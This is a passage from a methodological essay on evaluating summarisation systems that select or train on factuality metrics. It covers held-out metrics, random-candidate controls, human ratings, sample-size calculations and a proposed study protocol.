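Annotators ranked the FENICE mixture and MBR alone highest on average, and differed relatively little about them. The baseline and the FIZZ mixture ranked about the same, and the human-written summaries came last. But annotators were ranking the summaries by which was best overall. MBR alone ranked well despite having the lowest factuality rating of the four systems, and it had the highest informativeness rating. The rankings may therefore reflect how much the summaries covered more than how accurate they were.

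Soetedjo and colleagues describe the agreement between annotators as strong, with a Kendall correlation of 0.70 between their rankings. (The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.) However, for each article they kept only the highest of the correlations between the three pairs of annotators. If all three annotators always put the human-written summary last and ordered the other four at random, without ties, the average of these highest correlations would still be 0.67. The reported figure is therefore weak evidence that the annotators agreed on which system was better.

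The study also left out FENICE alone, which had scored best on FIZZ in every setting. Without it, the ratings can't show whether the mixture's small lead came from agreement between samples or from the source check. In one example from the same model and setting, FENICE alone and the mixture of FENICE and MBR chose the same summary. The example concerns a baby who was trapped under rubble for 22 hours after an earthquake in Nepal, and that summary gets the 22 hours right. The baseline summary says that the army searched for 22 hours, and the one chosen by MBR alone says that the father searched that long before calling the army.

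## Which design practices keep selection and evaluation apart in summarisation?

ConSUM hides the scores of the metrics it optimised and reports human ratings of a sample of the results. Other summarisation studies use different precautions. Each precaution removes one source of false gains but leaves others, so a sound design needs several.

### Human labels and a random candidate

The safest practice is to evaluate summaries with human judges instead of metrics. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, did this when they first reranked summaries with entailment models. They took alternative summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles from beam search and scored them with the formula that the simplest version of SummaC later used. Crowd workers then judged whether each summary sentence was correct given the article, and a summary counted as incorrect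 if any of its sentences was incorrect.

One study compared five entailment models on 107 validation articles. Each article had five candidate summaries, including at least one correct and one incorrect.

| How the summary was chosen | Incorrect summaries |
|---|---|
| Beam search's own first choice | 42.1% |
| Random candidate | 50.7% |
| DA | 51.4% |
| SSE | 45.8% |
| ESIM | 39.3% |
| InferSent | 38.3% |
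| BERT | **28.0%** |

The random candidate is a valuable control. SSE did better than a random choice but worse than beam search, so its scores contained some information about correctness, though less than the summariser's own ranking. Compared only with random candidates, SSE would have looked successful. The control adds almost no work for automatic metrics, because a random candidate's expected score is the pool's average. But it doesn't expose metric bias, because a candidate chosen with a biased metric also scores higher on that metric than a random one.

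Falke and colleagues then used ESIM to rerank summaries of 100 test articles, because their BERT model wasn't ready in time. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Reranking replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one 11 times and did the reverse 14 times. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 69% of the time, so the result shows no improvement but doesn't establish harm. The test also used all 100 beam search outputs per article instead of five. A larger pool is more likely to contain a summary that the metric overrates, which may be why the validation gain disappeared, but the new articles alone could also explain it.

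Later metrics did better on a simpler test from the same study, in which a metric must pick the correct sentence in each of 373 pairs. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) reports that its question-answering metric beat the entailment models. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), which introduced DAE, reports near-human performance. But success on pairs doesn't guarantee success in reranking. In Falke and colleagues' experiments, ESIM made the fewest mistakes on the pairs, yet BERT was much better at choosing among five summaries.

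### A composite selection metric

Another precaution is to select with several metrics at once, so that no single metric's errors decide the winner. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, adopted it because they found that ranking by one metric often overfitted to that metric and hurt the scores on others. They generated ten candidates per article with beam search and ranked them by

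$$0.29\,\text{FactCC} - 0.29\,\text{DAE} + 1.97\,\text{BERTScore} + 0.94\,\text{QuestEval} - 1.91$$

DAE has a minus sign because it is an error rate here. BERTScore precision is computed against the article and measures how closely the summary's words match the article's. Wan and colleagues fitted the weights by linear regression on human judgements of other summaries.

They also ranked the candidates by each metric separately. These are the results for BART on XSum:

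| Ranked by | BERTScore precision | FactCC | DAE errors (lower is better) | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search's own order | 89.45 | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 |
| BERTScore precision | **90.15** | 22.10 | 56.33 | 37.98 |
| FactCC | 89.44 | **41.93** | 63.47 | 37.01 |
| DAE | 89.54 | 23.27 | **50.82** | 37.28 |
| QuestEval | 89.61 | 23.07 | 60.35 | **41.17** |
| Composite | 89.79 | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 |

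Ranking by FactCC raised FactCC by 19 points and changed the other three scores by less than 0.05. Ranking by BERTScore precision, by contrast, also cut DAE errors by seven points. The composite improved all four scores and achieved at least 90% of the possible gain on FactCC and DAE.

All four metrics took part in the selection, so their apparent broad agreement includes no held-out metric. The weights are also a poor guide to how much each metric contributed. Multiplying each metric's improvement by its weight shows that FactCC accounted for 41% of the rise in the composite score, DAE 29%, QuestEval 24% and BERTScore only 6%. BERTScore contributed little despite having by far the largest weight, because it barely varies between candidates. The largest contribution came from FactCC, whose improvement was not confirmed by the other metrics. Standardising the metrics before combining them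 makes this kind of imbalance easier to see.

Wan and colleagues also tested the composite on WikiHow, a collection of how-to guides that was not used to set the weights, and all four scores improved again. This suggests that the weights carry over to new data, but the study used the same four metrics to select summaries and to evaluate them. Rank ensembles in translation have the same limitation.

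Training on a composite reward has a similar effect. It prevents losses on the metrics included in the reward, but not on anything left out. In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained summarisers of Chinese customer-service conversations by reinforcement learning. When they rewarded their smaller model only for BERTScore, its BERTScore rose from 76.6 to 83.1 while its ROUGE-1 fell from 50.9 to 47.2. Adding ROUGE to the reward raised ROUGE-1 to 58.0 and left BERTScore almost unchanged.

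### What the human ratings added

Wan and colleagues' independent check was a human study of 200 articles from each dataset. Three workers rated each summary for factual errors, and the majority decided. Other workers picked the most and least informative of five summaries. The informativeness score is the percentage of "most" picks minus the percentage of "least" picks.

The study included a second method, called lookahead. As beam search writes a summary, lookahead completes the text for each likely next token and favours tokens whose completed summaries score well on BERTScore precision. On XSum, the automatic and human results were:

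| Method | FactCC | DAE errors | QuestEval | No factual error, according to people | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 | 43.5% | 1.8 |
| Composite ranking | **40.1** | 51.5 | **40.1** | 49.5% | 1.0 |
| Lookahead | 23.4 | **50.0** | 39.2 | **56.5%** | **17.7** |

The ranking method raised the FactCC score by 17 points and lookahead raised it by less than half a point, yet people found a larger improvement with lookahead. Wan and colleagues also noticed this conflict, and they attribute ranking's first place on the average of the four metrics to the method having optimised those metrics.

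The human evidence for ranking is modest. Its six-point gain has a standard error of five points if the two sets of ratings are treated as separate samples. Lookahead's 13-point gain is harder to explain by chance. On CNN/DailyMail, people found no error in 98.0% of the beam search summaries and 98.5% of those from each new method, so there was almost no room for improvement.

Wan and colleagues also trained a summariser on summaries selected for faithfulness, then used that summariser to produce training data for the next. Over five rounds, DAE errors fell from 58.8 to 45.9, but ROUGE-L also fell, from 36.6 to 33.6. The human study didn't cover these models, even though repeated selection gives a metric's errors more chances to accumulate.

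### Hiding the metric or holding another one out

ConSUM's designers replaced the optimised metric's scores with dashes, which stops readers from mistaking a guaranteed maximum for evidence. However, related metrics remain visible, and the dashes hide useful information. In Wan and colleagues' results, the clearest sign of overfitting is that the score on FactCC, the optimised metric, rose 19 points while the scores reported beside it stayed flat. Printing the optimised score under a label such as "selection score" would prevent the mistake and still let readers make this comparison.

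Studies usually also evaluate with a held-out metric, one that was not used for optimisation. Recent studies that train summarisers on factuality signals have all included at least one, though these metrics vary in how separate they are from the training signal.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o mark unsupported passages in about 112,000 summaries, then trained models to avoid such passages. One of their evaluation metrics, G-Eval, also uses GPT-4o to judge summaries, so any kind of error that GPT-4o misses will go unmarked in both the training labels and the evaluation. AlignScore is a better check because it was trained separately. It rose in all 12 combinations of model and training method on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations.

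Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, generated pairs of similar summaries and trained models to prefer the better one. They kept a pair only if SummaC and SBERTScore, which compares sentence embeddings of the summary and the article, agreed on the winner. This removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. For BART on XSum, the score on AlignScore, which was held out from training, rose from 61.9 to 86.6.

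AlignScore and SummaC are both entailment-based, so some of that rise could come from shared errors. The ablations allow a rough check. If shared errors mattered much, training on SummaC alone should raise AlignScore more than training on SBERTScore alone. It did so in only 8 of 16 settings, as expected by chance. But all three metrics compare the summary with the article and could reward copying.

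Mei and colleagues also trained models on SAMSum, with a reward that combined ROUGE, BERTScore, length and a score based on GPT-4's judgements. Adding the GPT-4 score raised the share of supported claims from 69% to 84%, as measured by HHEM, a held-out detector of unsupported statements. Instead of human raters, they used WorldPM, a model that predicts human preferences. They cite evidence that WorldPM is as reliable as human annotators, but it is still a metric and can share biases with the GPT-4-based reward.

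| Study | Optimised | Graded with | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falke and colleagues | Entailment model | Human labels | 100 test articles |
| Wan and colleagues | FactCC, DAE, QuestEval, BERTScore precision | The same four, ROUGE-L, BERTScore against references | 200 articles per dataset |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o error labels | G-Eval with GPT-4o, AlignScore, BARTScore | None |
| Ye and colleagues | SummaC, SBERTScore | AlignScore, FactCC, BARTScore, ROUGE-L, ChatGPT | None |
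| Mei and colleagues | ROUGE, BERTScore, length, GPT-4-based score | ROUGE, BERTScore, HHEM, WorldPM | None |
| Soetedjo and colleagues (ConSUM) | MENLI with FENICE or FIZZ | Both source metrics except where used for selection, MENLI, UniEval, ROUGE and others | 50 articles |

The three studies without human ratings give readers no way to verify the full metric gains they report. A held-out metric can also have a well-known weakness, even if its design differs from that of the optimised metric. For instance, *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) uses a language-model critic and grades the results with DAE, FactCC and QAFactEval, which all differ from the critic. But in tests by Durmus and colleagues, DAE and FactCC had correlated more strongly with copying than with human ratings.

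### Copying, length and informativeness

A summary can become more factual by copying the source or by saying less, so a factuality score should be reported with measures of how much the summary copies and how much it says. These measures don't establish that a gain in factuality is real, but they can reveal when it came from one of these easy routes.

Wan and colleagues measured copying with MINT, a score for how far a summary departs from the article's wording. Compared with beam search on XSum, lookahead increased the share of fully factual summaries by 30% in relative terms and lowered abstractiveness by 7%. They argue that the gain outweighs the loss. But the two percentages are on different scales, and a small increase in copying might still account for much of the gain. Testing this would have required a comparison with copying alone, like the one Ladhak and colleagues made.

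Informativeness is harder to measure automatically. Among the methods in Wan and colleagues' human study, lookahead had a lower ROUGE-L score than all the others except sampling, yet people found its summaries the most informative on both datasets. A drop in ROUGE-L alone therefore does not show that a summary has lost content.

Ye and colleagues' results suggest such a loss more directly. They asked ChatGPT to compare 500 of their summaries per dataset with those the same models produced before factuality training. The new summaries won fewer than half of the comparisons in seven of eight settings. When they asked for reasons, they found that the preferred summaries contained more detail and that the new ones left some of it out, which reduced the risk of errors. Ye and colleagues regard much of the lost detail as unnecessary, but some of the rise in AlignScore probably came from making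 fewer claims.

Controlling length can limit this effect. Mei and colleagues rewarded summaries for being close in length to the human-written ones. A model can still fill that length with safe but unimportant statements, so the summaries still need to be rated for informativeness.

### An upper bound

An oracle row, like the one in ConSUM's results, gives an upper bound against which to judge the gains. A two-point gain means far more if the candidate pool allowed only three points than if it allowed 40. The row also shows whether poor results might be due to a pool with too few good candidates.

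However, the bound applies to the metric's score, so it includes the metric's errors. Wan and colleagues found that the best available score rose with the number of beams on all four metrics, and concluded that larger beams contain more faithful summaries. They may be right, but the optimiser's curse would also raise the best score if all the summaries were equally faithful. Human labels avoid this problem. Falke and colleagues' labels showed that 107 of 200 validation articles had both a correct and an incorrect summary among five candidates, so selection could have determined whether the chosen summary was correct for just over half of the articles.

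### Fixing the settings in advance

Researchers also use metric scores to choose weights, prompts and training options. As with ConSUM's weight, choosing them on validation articles still lets the method adapt to the errors of any metrics reused in the final test. The faithfulness weight in lookahead has the same problem, because Wan and colleagues chose it by averaging all their metrics on development data. Tuning on human labels, as they did for the composite, is better. A cheaper alternative is to divide the metrics into two groups, keeping related metrics together, and use one group for tuning and the other for the test.

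Ye and colleagues tried two ways of generating training pairs and reported the better result for each model. For GPT-J on XSum, the AlignScore was 75.8 with one and 70.9 with the other. They did the same for the main competing method, so the comparison is fair, but reporting the better of two results tends to overstate both methods' scores.

Researchers should also choose the evaluation metric before they see the results. In Huang and colleagues' SAMSum results, BARTScore fell in 8 of the 12 cases where AlignScore rose. BARTScore measures how probable the source is, given the summary, under a separate BART model. Huang and colleagues suspected that BARTScore was unsuitable because their training method lowers the probability of unfaithful words, and they drew no conclusions from it. They may be right, and they did report the scores, but they gave this reason after seeing the results. A metric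 can serve as a check only if researchers are prepared to accept an unfavourable result.

### Many held-out metrics and people together

In translation, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) combined several precautions against metric interference in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They used CometKiwi only to select from up to 1,024 translations, and graded the results with BLEU, chrF++ and four neural metrics that compare a translation with a human reference. Four bilingual annotators also rated 50 English-to-Japanese segments on a scale up to 100.

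| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Human rating of one sample | Human rating of the best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Scores on the neural metrics also rose steadily in the six language pairs with plentiful training data, while BLEU and chrF++ scores levelled off or fell after 16 to 32 candidates. For Japanese, the human ratings supported the neural metrics.

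In English-to-Icelandic translation, the same disagreement had a different explanation. The neural metrics kept rising, while BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found that many of the selected translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. BLEU and chrF++ reflected this fault, but none of the neural metrics did, even with a human reference. A larger set of held-out metrics can reveal a conflict, but people have to resolve it, and a human study in one setting may not apply to another. This is a reason to collect ratings on both XSum and CNN/DailyMail when evaluating summarisation.

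The comparison with a single sample isolates the effect of selection because the sample serves as a random-candidate control. It doesn't measure a user's gain over greedy decoding, which also avoids unlucky samples. Falke and colleagues measure both by using a random candidate and the ordinary output as baselines.

### How many articles people need to rate

Human ratings help only if there are enough of them. Suppose raters score two systems' summaries of the same n articles. Let δ be the true average difference between the systems and σ the standard deviation of the difference from article to article. To have an 80% chance of detecting δ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the study needs about

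$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. In ConSUM's human study, the best mixture led the baseline by 0.08 points on a five-point scale. Assuming σ is 0.8, detecting a true difference of that size takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / 0.08² = 784 articles. The study used 50 articles, which would have given it about an 11% chance of detecting that difference.

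| True difference on a five-point scale | Articles needed if σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,007 |
| 0.08 | 784 |
| 0.10 | 502 |
| 0.20 | 125 |
| 0.30 | 56 |

The number of articles needed depends heavily on σ. To detect a difference of 0.08, the study would need 306 articles if σ is 0.5 and 1,764 if it is 1.2. A small pilot study can provide an estimate of σ. Using more raters per article reduces σ somewhat, but it can't remove the variation between articles.

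The same formula works for correct/incorrect labels. In Falke and colleagues' test, reranking changed the label for 25 of 100 articles, which makes σ about 0.5. Detecting a three-point difference would therefore take roughly 2,200 articles.

Such studies are affordable. Rating two summaries of each of 784 articles three times takes 4,704 judgements. At the 25 cents per judgement that Wan and colleagues paid, including a bonus, this would cost about $1,200. Raters don't need to see the articles for which both systems chose the same summary, because the difference there is zero, but those articles still count towards the sample size n.

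The quality of the ratings matters as much as their number. Wan and colleagues admitted only workers who could describe the factual errors in three test summaries. Soetedjo and colleagues required a record of at least 50 approved tasks and a 90% approval rate, but such a record doesn't show that a worker can spot a subtle error.

### A protocol

A study of MBR decoding with a factuality metric could combine these practices in the following order:

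1. **Choose the metrics and the main comparison.** List the selection metrics, the tuning metrics and the held-out metrics before generating anything. Include a held-out metric with different training data and a different method from the selection metrics. Name human-rated factuality as the main outcome.
2. **Separate the articles.** Set aside one group for tuning, another for a pilot and a third for the final test.
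3. **Tune and freeze the system.** Choose the weights, the number of candidates and the decoding settings on the tuning articles, using human labels or the tuning metrics. Make no changes after this step.
4. **Run a pilot with human raters.** Test whether the raters can find known errors, estimate σ, and decide the smallest difference worth detecting. Calculate the number of test articles from these figures.
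5. **Generate one pool of candidates per test article.** Draw the pseudo-references separately. Every selection method should choose from the same pool, so that differences between methods can't come from different candidates.
6. **Select the summaries.** Include the model's ordinary output, a random candidate, MBR decoding alone, the source metric alone and the combination. Without the two single methods, the study can't show which part of the combination helped.
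7. **Collect the human ratings.** Show the summaries in random order without the names of the methods. Ask about factuality and informativeness separately, and have several people rate every summary.
8. **Compute the automatic scores.** Report the held-out metrics, an oracle row for each, and the amount of copying, the length and the number of claims under each method. Print the selection metrics in a separate, labelled column.
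9. **Analyse the paired differences.** Compare the methods article by article and give a confidence interval for the main comparison. Report every metric named in the first step, including those that disagree.
10. **Release the candidates, scores and ratings.** Other researchers can then regrade the same selections with metrics that didn't exist when the study began.
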